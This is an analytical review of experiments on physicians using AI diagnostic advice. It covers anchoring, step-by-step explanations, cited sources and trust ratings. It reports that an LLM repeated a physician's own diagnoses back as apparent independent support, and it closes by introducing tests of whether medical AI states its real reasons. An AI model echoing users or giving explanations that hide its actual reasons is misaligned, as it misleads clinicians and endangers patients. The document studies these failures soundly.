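In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants with more professional experience relied less on the AI, while time pressure increased its influence. Similarly, in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled the most experienced radiologists less often than the others, though even they were sometimes misled.

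*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate, whether they believed it came from an AI or a radiologist. This suggests that some of the apparent trust in machines is ordinary deference to advice.

Explanations can also affect specialists in different ways. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* measured how accurately 76 dermatologists told melanomas from harmless moles, first with AI predictions alone and then with explanations added. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. But only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

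### Advice before or after the physician's judgement

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of events. In half of the conditions, participants answered alone, then saw the advice and answered again. In the other half, they saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same either way. Physicians were 2 points more accurate when they saw the advice first (95% confidence interval from 5.0 points less accurate to 9.1 points more accurate).

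The researchers nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Their main evidence is that more participants were deferential when the advice came first. The increase was largest among physicians who read the text, at 19 points. After adjustment for differences between participants, it was 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 4.4 points to an increase of 28.6. The order made no difference to physicians who saw only the prediction. This pattern would be expected if text anchors physicians' thinking more than a label does, but it could also be chance, and it relies on the same flawed measure of deference. The researchers call the result clear evidence for having the human go first in the preprint, but are more careful in the published abstract, in Stanford's *All Publications*, where they conclude only that showing the AI's diagnosis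 first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

In a trial with written cases, seeing the AI's answer first was, if anything, an advantage. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested 70 US physicians on the cases that Goh and colleagues had used and scored them with the same 19-point rubric. The physicians worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians read its analysis before writing their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its reply. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's and criticising each one.

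Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis before answering and 82% when they saw it after giving their own answers. The second group had scored 75% before seeing it. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

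This doesn't contradict the worry about anchoring. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, and following an adviser that good usually helps, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong. Even so, among physicians who saw the AI's analysis second, the score for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, while it rose in 52.

Physicians could still catch an error that was easy to check. The AI told one physician that a patient had a fever, although the case gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold. The physician pointed this out, and the AI corrected itself.

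Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for gains that Goh and colleagues did not find with ordinary GPT-4. Two other differences may have contributed. The physicians pasted the full text of each case into the system, so they did not need to know how to write a good prompt, and only 8% had never used such a system, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

### When the AI sees the physician's answer

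Having the physician answer first can influence the AI's analysis if the AI then reads that answer. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before it considered the physician's views, but an LLM processes its entire prompt before it starts to write, so it cannot set the physician's answer aside.

The researchers checked 58 cases for signs that the physician's answers had influenced the AI. The AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not been given them, and in 48% when it had. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The sample covered only two of the six written cases, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

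For the woman with the recent knee replacement, this could remove the benefit of a second opinion. If her doctor types "pneumonia, bronchitis or heart failure" along with the notes, the AI may return those three diagnoses with a good reason for each and never mention the clot. The doctor would probably take this as independent support, although part of it is her own opinion repeated. As its title indicates, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) is concerned with how physicians can improve the AI's advice when they are on the right track and worsen it when they are mistaken.

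A physician can avoid both kinds of anchoring by writing down a diagnosis, keeping it out of the first prompt, and comparing it with the AI's answer afterwards. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes nearly the same procedure, with a neutral first prompt and a record of both judgements, but presents it as a hypothesis to test. Under the instructions reproduced in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, the AI has to ask whether the physician wants to share an assessment, and it analyses the case without one if the physician declines.

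Answering first also takes longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 seconds for those who saw the AI's analysis first. Among physicians who followed the instructions fully, the difference was 92 seconds.

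## Radiologists reading step-by-step explanations

The most favourable evidence for written explanations comes from radiologists. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists who read a step-by-step explanation made more correct diagnoses than those who saw a short answer or a list of possibilities. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice when the AI was wrong. By contrast, LLM text was the least helpful kind of support for the primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions.

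The 101 participants worked in the United States and had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a series of picture quizzes in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had about 55 words of history and one or two CT or MRI images. The original quizzes are multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type their own diagnosis, with no time limit.

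The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice, with any errors left in, as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation.

| Support | Radiologists | Average length of AI text | Accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 63 words | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
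| List of five | 30 | 209 words | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 189 words | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists' accuracy was 7.2 points higher with the step-by-step explanation than with the bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than with the list (3.2 to 16.3). Specialists reading cases from their own field also scored 13.0 points higher with step-by-step text than without AI, compared with a gain of 3.7 points with the list. The three groups with AI found its advice about equally helpful, so the advantage did not depend on liking one format more. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

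The GPT-4 version dates from February 2024. The article dates the experiment to late 2025, but a preprint from March 2025, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*, reports the same results, so the experiment must be older.

### One case in three formats

One patient was a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for several years and had four days of pain and inflammation in it. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and abnormally dense bone in the spine. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. She had a uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye.

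Spitzer and colleagues produced the three formats by giving GPT-4 the same case with three different prompts:

| Format | What the prompt asked for | GPT-4's conclusion | Its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | A diagnosis | Cancer that has spread, probably from the right eye and possibly from a melanoma | The mass, the inflammation and the blindness suggest a tumour in the eye, and the other scans show that cancer has spread |
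| List of five | A list of diagnoses with explanations | Metastatic carcinoma, followed by lymphoma, an inflammatory disease of the eye socket, sarcoma and sarcoidosis | The liver, lymph nodes and spine are common sites for carcinoma to spread to, and each alternative fits less well |
| Step-by-step explanation | A diagnosis explained step by step | Melanoma of the eye that has spread | Years of blindness suggest a long-standing disease of the eye, and the scans show cancer elsewhere in the body |

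The list never mentions melanoma. It even suggests that the mass in the eye socket may have spread there from elsewhere in the body rather than started in the eye. The step-by-step explanation avoids this mistake by using the long history of blindness.

In this case, even the bare diagnosis comes with a few sentences of reasons. The researchers describe the format as having no explanation or only a very brief one, which often repeats the case description. The experiment therefore sometimes compares long reasoning with brief reasoning rather than with none.

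The step-by-step explanation is also flawed, because it counts the removal of the eye as "pathological confirmation" although the case gives no laboratory result. A radiologist could notice this by rereading the case, but the diagnosis would still be right.

### Did the reasoning expose errors?

If the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, those who read it should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses. The researchers classified each piece of advice by whether its diagnosis and explanation were each correct, then counted how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. When the AI gave a list of diagnoses, they counted only agreement with the first.

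| AI diagnosis | AI explanation | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The comparison with the list supports the researchers' account. When a wrong diagnosis had a wrong explanation, radiologists followed it 80.0% of the time if it headed a list and 30.4% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning. But radiologists who saw the bare diagnosis followed it about as rarely, 30.6% of the time, and did slightly better still when the short explanation was right.

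These figures come from very few cases. Four of the 20 step-by-step diagnoses were wrong. The 23 radiologists made 92 judgements about those four and followed the AI in 28. Five of the bare diagnoses were wrong, and radiologists followed them in about 34 of 120 judgements. The difference between the two rates is uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction, so step-by-step reasoning could have reduced over-reliance somewhat or increased it.

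The percentages and group sizes also show that the 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis came from following correct advice more often, and that catching the AI's errors contributed little or nothing. Radiologists with step-by-step text gave the AI's correct diagnosis in about 340 of their 460 answers (73.9%), compared with about 320 of 480 (66.7%) for those with the bare diagnosis. That difference is already 7.2 points, so correct answers in cases where the AI was wrong must have added about the same amount to both groups' accuracy.

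Radiologists don't seem to have relied much on the quality of the reasoning either. They followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was wrong and 90.8% of the time when it was right. Patients benefit when a radiologist accepts a correct diagnosis despite a faulty explanation, and experienced radiologists may have recognised the disease themselves. But if they had judged the advice mainly by checking its steps, they should have followed it less often when the steps were wrong.

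The experiment also had no step-by-step explanations that were sound but led to a wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues expected this, because the reasoning is supposed to lead to the diagnosis. So the experiment could not test what happens when every statement in the reasoning is true but the conclusion is wrong, as would happen with the woman with the knee replacement if she had a clot instead of pneumonia.

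The radiologists gave only one answer per case, after seeing any advice, so there is no way to calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR). Some of those who appeared to follow a wrong AI diagnosis may have reached it on their own.

### Different prompts, different answers

The three prompts affected how often GPT-4 was right as well as how its advice was presented. Its diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases with the step-by-step prompt and 75% with the prompt for a bare diagnosis. With the prompt for a list of diagnoses, the first one was correct in 65%. A radiologist who copied the AI every time would therefore have done best with the step-by-step text, even without reading the reasoning.

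The difference between 80% and 75% is one case out of 20. Radiologists followed about 92% of the correct step-by-step diagnoses, so one more correct diagnosis adds about 4.6 points of accuracy, nearly two-thirds of the advantage over the bare diagnosis. The rest comes from radiologists following correct diagnoses slightly more often, 92% of the time compared with 89%.

Spitzer and colleagues regard the differences in accuracy between prompts as realistic, since a hospital that chooses a prompt also gets the answers it produces. The comparison is fair for a hospital deciding how to set up GPT-4, but it can't show whether radiologists judge the same advice better when they see the reasoning. The researchers made two further checks to find out.

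The first was a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. The advantage of step-by-step text remained, with the odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times as high as with the bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5) and about 2.8 times as high as with the list (1.9 to 4.0).

However, adjusting for wrong explanations may exaggerate this advantage. The reported percentages imply that 8 of the 16 correct step-by-step diagnoses came with a wrong explanation, compared with only 2 of the 15 correct bare diagnoses. A text three times as long has more room for mistakes. If wrong explanations generally go with lower accuracy, the regression overstates the benefit of step-by-step text by adjusting for errors that come with the format. The regression also treats all correct diagnoses alike, although some were probably much easier for a radiologist to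 recognise than others.

The second check kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right in all three formats, or both wrong in all three. In these cases, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step text. The step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage.

This check comes closest in the experiment to holding the advice constant, but it is weak. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and with accuracy this high, the AI must have been right in nearly all of them, which left little room for one format to do better than another. Spitzer and colleagues point out that the restriction removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It also removes the cases in which the prompts produced different answers, which make the main result hard to interpret.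 The check therefore can't rule out a real benefit from the reasoning, but the clear disadvantage of the list disappeared once the advice was the same.

A third analysis adjusted for the time radiologists took and for the length of both the AI's text and the radiologists' answers. With these adjustments, the advantage of step-by-step text over no AI fell to 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 8.1), and its advantage over the bare diagnosis fell to 2.5 points (no confidence interval reported). Length is hard to separate from format, because each format had its own typical length.

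Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so chance differences between the groups could also have affected the results. Of the 156 who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish and 11 failed an attention check. If less patient radiologists quit because of the longer texts, those who stayed in the groups given those texts may have been more careful from the start.

### Why a list may narrow attention

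A list of possible diagnoses led radiologists to accept more errors, which is surprising because doctors write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a radiologist may choose the best of the five without asking whether the right diagnosis is missing. A single line of reasoning leaves the alternatives open, so a radiologist who finds a fault in it has to look for another diagnosis.

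They base this on an older experiment about fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in *Fault trees* (1978) that people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out, and judged a cause to be more important when the diagram split it into two branches. Spitzer and colleagues add that the illusion of completeness grows with the number of options, but in the 1978 experiment more detail had only small effects.

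This explanation fits the case of the woman with the eye tumour well, because melanoma was not among the five diagnoses. But it can apply directly to only four of the 20 cases. In the other 16, the right diagnosis was first or second on the list. In three of these it was second, so radiologists who followed the AI and chose the first diagnosis had also been shown the right one. They may have trusted the order of the list, although GPT-4 had not calculated any probabilities to produce it.

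The list's wrong diagnoses may also have been more tempting than those in the other formats. The list was wrong in more cases, and "metastatic carcinoma" reasonably describes the condition of a patient with cancer in the liver, lymph nodes and spine. Radiologists might have accepted that diagnosis just as often if it had appeared alone.

In a press release, LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where several of the researchers work, warns that short answers and unelaborated lists can lead to misplaced confidence. The figures don't support the warning about short answers, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses no more often with short answers than with step-by-step text. Calling the lists unelaborated is also inaccurate, since they were the longest of the three formats and the published example includes a reason for or against each diagnosis.

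Lists can also lead doctors to consider more diagnoses. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), McDuff and colleagues asked 20 clinicians to work through 302 difficult published cases, with two clinicians reading each case. Both could use search engines and standard references, and one also had an LLM built for diagnosis. Clinicians with the LLM wrote more comprehensive lists of possible diagnoses. However, their task was to produce a list, while the radiologists had to choose one answer.

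### Other tests of written reasoning

No direct replication of the radiology experiment seems to have appeared. The closest later test, from Seoul National University Hospital, was published in *Radiology* in August 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with help from LLMs. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, which interpreted the images itself, was right in only 27%. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the readers first diagnosed the cases without help and chose from multiple-choice options.

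Better reasoning made the LLMs' advice more convincing whether it was right or wrong. Higher-quality reasoning lowered the odds that a reader rejected a correct suggestion by 21% and raised the odds that a reader accepted an incorrect one by 71%. In one case, the LLM wrongly suggested a synovial sarcoma for a 50-year-old woman with a mass in the front of her chest wall. Its reasoning scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, it correctly identified a rare fungal infection, with reasoning that scored 5 out of 5. Three of five readers had been wrong at first, but all five chose the right diagnosis after seeing the LLM's advice.

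The first of these cases, a wrong diagnosis with good reasons, was missing from the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. The Seoul researchers did not assign good or bad reasoning at random, though. An LLM may reason best about diagnoses that are nearly right, and those would tempt readers even without an explanation. More expert readers had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, which may partly explain why the experienced radiologists in the American experiment resisted most of the wrong step-by-step advice.

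One experiment outside medicine found the benefit that Spitzer and colleagues describe. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who read LLM explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, both the highest rates of any group. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. These explanations are easier to check than those in radiology, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a radiologist checking a step about a scan has to interpret the scan again.

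One small medical study did keep the AI's advice the same. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist checked 100 AI-written chest X-ray reports for clinically significant errors, then reviewed the same reports two weeks later with the AI's step-by-step reasoning included. The radiologist identified errors in 8 reports the first time and in the same 8 plus 3 more the second time. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds.

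At that rate, the reasoning added roughly half an hour over 100 reports, or ten minutes for each additional report with an error. That could be worthwhile if the errors were serious. But the radiologist always reviewed the reports without the reasoning first, so a second look alone might have found the same errors. The study also didn't independently check whether the three reports were really wrong.

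In another part of the study, Huang and colleagues used an LLM to compare the reasoning with the reports, and found that the reasoning fully supported 95.8% of the reports' claims. Radiologists therefore can't expect to find many errors by looking for disagreements between the two, and have to compare both with the image.

### A cleaner trial

A cleaner version of the American experiment would use one step-by-step AI answer for each case. One group would see the whole answer and another only its final diagnosis, so both would get the same advice. A third group could see a list of diagnoses with that one at the top, and the researchers would control whether the right answer appeared further down. This design would also keep the AI's original reasoning, though that text may not reflect its real reasons. If researchers instead asked an LLM to justify a diagnosis they had chosen, they would be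 testing a post-hoc explanation, like the texts in the X-ray and skin experiments.

Another group should read a text of the same length that gives background on the disease but no argument for the diagnosis. If this group did equally well, the benefit would come from spending longer on the case or from being reminded of facts about the disease. Radiologists would also have to record a diagnosis before seeing the advice so that researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR.

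Most importantly, the trial would need many more wrong AI diagnoses, some with obvious flaws in the reasoning and some without. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in how often radiologists follow wrong advice, each group would need about 290 judgements of wrong advice. That assumes the judgements are independent, and the number would be higher because each radiologist makes several. Spitzer and colleagues had 92 such judgements in the step-by-step group.

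## Dermatologists judging cited sources

Doctors can check a citation by reading a guideline or textbook that the AI did not write and seeing whether it supports the advice. This seems easier than checking a step in an AI's reasoning about a scan, which requires a radiologist to look at the scan again. If explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, citations should be among the most useful kinds. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how 46 physicians used CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which answers questions about skin disease and shows its sources. The physicians became more accurate overall, but when CORA was wrong and they thought a source supported it, they gave up a right answer about two-thirds of the time.

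### How CORA finds its sources

An LLM working alone answers from what it learned in training, and it can invent a reference. CORA uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that software first searches a fixed library and then gives the LLM the passages it found along with the question. For the physicians' questions, the library held 72 European guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook, cut into short passages. CORA works in six steps:

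1. A planning LLM decides which parts of the library to search. It may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. The software represents the question and every passage as lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and retrieves the 50 passages closest to the question.
3. The planning LLM judges whether these passages contain enough information to answer the question. If they do not, it writes down what is missing.
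4. It rewrites the query to find the missing information, and the software searches again. The search ends when the planning LLM judges the passages sufficient, or after three rounds.
5. A ranking program orders all the passages by relevance and keeps the best ten.
6. A second LLM receives the question and the ten numbered passages. Its instructions are to answer from those passages alone and to list the numbers of the ones it used.

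Suppose the question is how to treat severe acne in a pregnant woman. The first search might return passages about acne drugs but nothing about pregnancy. The planning LLM would record the gap, and a second search for acne treatment in pregnancy could find the passage that rules out isotretinoin, a drug that harms the fetus.

CORA has no step that compares the finished answer with its sources. The planning LLM evaluates the passages before the answer is written, and the list of numbers is only the second LLM's report of which passages it used. The LLM may also have been able to answer correctly without the passages. On exam questions like those the physicians saw, retrieval raised the accuracy of Llama 4, the model behind CORA in this study, by only 1.4 percentage points, and that of GPT-5 by only 0.3 points. Retrieval helped more with case reports published after the models' training ended,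 raising Llama 4's accuracy from 51.3% to 62.2% and GPT-5's from 77.1% to 80.5%.

For these comparisons, the researchers chose the physicians' questions from the 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions (45.5%) for which the planning LLM judged the passages sufficient. In a clinic, doctors would also ask questions that the library cannot answer, and CORA would probably cite weaker sources for those.

### Results from 736 decisions

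The physicians all worked in dermatology and came from 21 countries. Three were still in specialist training, and 20 had finished it at least ten years earlier. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For every question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. CORA gave no argument for its answer, so the passages were the only explanation. The physician marked each passage as supporting CORA's answer or not, and then kept or changed the original answer.

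The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation would not influence the ratings. They also had an LLM highlight the relevant sentences, which saved reading time. Nobody told the physicians whether CORA was right.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

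Because the physicians answered before they saw any advice, the counts also give two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often physicians who were wrong at first switched when the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often physicians who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong. The physicians were wrong at first in 215 decisions, and CORA was right in 171 of these. They were right at first in 521 decisions, and CORA was wrong in 48 of these.

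RAIR = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

RSR = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

The physicians therefore changed 17 right answers to wrong ones after wrong advice. They must have changed the other six when CORA's advice matched their answer, perhaps through a slip or because a passage made them doubt themselves.

These physicians changed their minds much more readily than the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues, whose RAIR was only 10%. The citations may partly explain the gap, but the tasks were also very different.

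### When a source seems to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues split the decisions by whether the physician had marked at least one passage as supporting CORA's answer, and found a large difference that the two overall rates do not show.

| | At least one supporting source | No supporting source | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
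| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When physicians thought the cited source supported the AI's advice, they were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice (higher RAIR), but less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong (lower RSR). This pattern fits persuasion, since physicians followed the advice more often whether or not it was correct. Physicians gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice, and in 15 of those cases they considered the source supportive.

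The dermatologists' judgement of the sources only weakly distinguished CORA's right answers from its wrong ones. They saw support in the sources in 71% of the cases where CORA could correct them (121 of 171), but also in 48% of the cases where it could mislead them (23 of 48).

In 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 of these. If they had followed CORA whenever a source seemed to support it and otherwise kept their own answer, they would have been right in 146, so they came close to following that rule. If they had always followed CORA, they would have been right in 171.

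The rule does worse than copying because missing support was a poor reason to reject CORA. When physicians saw no supporting source, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements. Physicians mostly kept their own answers in these cases, which preserved 23 right answers but left 33 wrong ones uncorrected.

CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 70.8% for the physicians alone. But these were exam questions that its library was supposed to cover, so the result doesn't justify copying CORA in a clinic.

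### How a genuine source can support a wrong answer

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma who has had palpitations for an hour. Her heart is beating regularly at 194 beats per minute. An AI without search recommended adenosine, the standard first drug for this kind of rhythm. The right answer was verapamil, because adenosine can narrow the airways of someone with asthma.

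That AI cited no sources. Suppose it had attached a genuine, current guideline passage recommending adenosine as the first drug for a fast, regular rhythm of this type. A physician who had to mark the passage as "supports" or "does not support" could reasonably choose "supports". But the passage supports adenosine for most patients with this rhythm, and the warning about asthma may be in a different passage that the search did not return.

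Whether the warning appears depends largely on the query. A search for how to treat the rhythm will find passages about the rhythm, but in the same case another AI searched specifically for the safety of adenosine in asthma, found the warning and changed its recommendation to verapamil. The woman with the penicillin allergy could be harmed in the same way if an LLM cited a sound guideline that recommends amoxicillin for pneumonia.

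Chanda and colleagues also point out that a source can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer right. They suggest that such a source may be more dangerous than no source, because it makes the answer look verifiable. They blame the way the display made wrong answers look well founded, not the physicians' judgement of the citations. That is too generous to the physicians, who, by the researchers' own explanation, did not reliably tell a source on the right topic from one that proved the answer.

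The highlighting may have made this harder. The LLM highlighted sentences relevant to the question or to any of the possible answers, which drew attention to the match in topic. But it was not given the answer CORA had chosen, so it should also have highlighted any sentences in the passages that favoured the physician's own answer.

Chanda and colleagues propose three changes to such systems: a warning when the search was weak, a label showing whether a source proves the answer or is only on the same subject, and a compulsory check before the doctor changes an answer. Their own experiment gives reason to doubt the compulsory check. The doctors had to judge every source before revising an answer, and they still abandoned 15 right answers for wrong advice that seemed to have support. The check might work better if doctors had to decide whether the passage applies to a patient with this history.

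### Did the citations change their minds?

The researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources, so the table cannot show that the sources caused physicians to switch. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already persuaded by it may have read the passages more favorably. Certainty could also explain both the ratings and the switching. A dermatologist who is sure of her own answer will probably find the passages unconvincing and keep it, while one who is half guessing may find them convincing and switch.

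The researchers tried to prevent this by telling physicians to judge support separately from whether they believed the answer, and by repeating the instruction above every rating. It is unclear how well people can follow such an instruction. But the passages themselves were probably part of the problem, because some wrong answers looked supported to more than one reader. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions, and a majority found at least one supporting source for 80.2% of them. CORA was right on 92.9% of these questions and on 65.8% of the rest. So about 24 answers were wrong, and about 11 of those had a source that most of the raters considered supportive.

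The key groups are also small, with 23 and 25 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for RSR is 17.2% to 52.6% with perceived support and 79.2% to 100% without it. The intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but they are also wide, so the size of the difference is much less certain than its direction.

No group saw CORA's answer without sources, so we don't know whether the citations made physicians more or less likely to accept errors overall. They may have helped in the 25 cases where the physician was right and found no support for the wrong advice, and done harm in the 23 where the physician did find support. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA either, so some of the rise in accuracy may have come from thinking about each question a second time.

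Other research suggests that citations can persuade readers just by being there. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which people without special expertise reported more trust in LLM answers with citations, even random ones. To test physicians properly, researchers would have to vary the answers and the sources separately. Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing both right and wrong recommendations with sources that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them, and with no sources.

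### Studies that measure trust

Several studies have tested whether showing sources makes clinicians trust AI advice more. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) is a randomized evaluation of UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text with each answer. As its title indicates, the sources increased trust.

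*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that broke cancer treatment recommendations into single claims and linked each claim to a guideline. The 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings, about 21 each. The share who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making the advice transparent.

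The trial's abstract doesn't report trust separately for right and wrong recommendations, so the overall increase could reflect better judgement or only persuasion.

Whether the extra trust is justified depends partly on how good the checks are. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes the method. An LLM writes an answer from guideline passages and splits it into facts, typically about seven. For each fact, the software retrieves new passages, and the LLM labels the fact true or false. The LLM then rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times, before it rewrites the whole answer.

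Vladika and colleagues tested the method on 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment. It improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse. But it caught only 46% of the wrong facts in these cases, and 47% in a separate set of 60 questions about prostate and breast cancer. If a doctor saw each fact with a link to a guideline, the wrong facts it missed would look as well checked as the others.

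Such errors would be rare, since most of the facts were already right. But in the test questions, even the best linking method put the correct passage first for only 75% of the facts, and among the top three for 92%. A doctor who followed each link might notice a mismatch, but would have to read about seven passages per answer.

Checking facts one at a time can also miss omissions, such as the woman's penicillin allergy. But the method includes the question among its sources, so if the question mentions the allergy, checking the advice to give amoxicillin could still reveal the conflict.

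Yan and colleagues did report trust in right and wrong answers separately. They studied GPT-o3, an OpenAI model that can search the literature, use a clinical calculator or examine part of an image without being told to, and that shows these steps to the user. AI systems that choose which tools to use are often called agentic. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases with images, mostly from exams and textbooks. They compared GPT-o3's reasoning with that of the same model without tools, then ranked the final answers of both versions and of GPT-4o, an older model that answered without showing its reasoning.

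The physicians preferred GPT-o3's reasoning with tools in 265 cases (84%), in 119 of them mainly because it cited literature or guidelines. In 15 of the 50 cases where they rejected the reasoning, the problem was that GPT-o3 had found relevant evidence but misapplied it.

Each model could name up to five answers and was counted as right if any one of them matched. Even so, GPT-o3 with tools was right in only 110 of 315 cases. The physicians ranked its answer first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was right (95.5%) and in 49 of the 205 where it was wrong (23.9%). When the same model had no tools, they ranked its answer first in 47% of the cases where it was right and 27.4% of those where it was wrong. On these figures, the physicians were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the model used tools.

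The ranking makes this comparison unreliable, however. Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance, and a right answer ranked second or third as unjustified distrust. But one answer had to come first even if all three were wrong, and if two were right, one of them had to come second or third. GPT-o3 with tools nearly always came first when it was right, so in those cases a right answer from the version without tools could hardly ever come first. This probably explains much of the apparent distrust of the version without tools.

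A first-place ranking also shows only that a physician preferred an answer to two others, and she might have rejected all three in a clinic. The physicians did not record their own diagnoses before seeing the answers, so nobody can calculate how often GPT-o3's searches would have led them to correct a wrong diagnosis or abandon a right one.

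## Tests of whether medical AI states its real reasons

A physician can check whether a cited guideline is genuine and whether a stated finding is in the record. Neither these checks nor grading with a rubric can show whether the guideline or finding influenced the AI's answer. Researchers can test this without access to the model's inner workings by changing its input. They can remove information the model gave as a reason and see whether the answer changes. They can also add a medically irrelevant hint and see whether the answer follows it and whether the explanation mentions it.

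### Planting a hint

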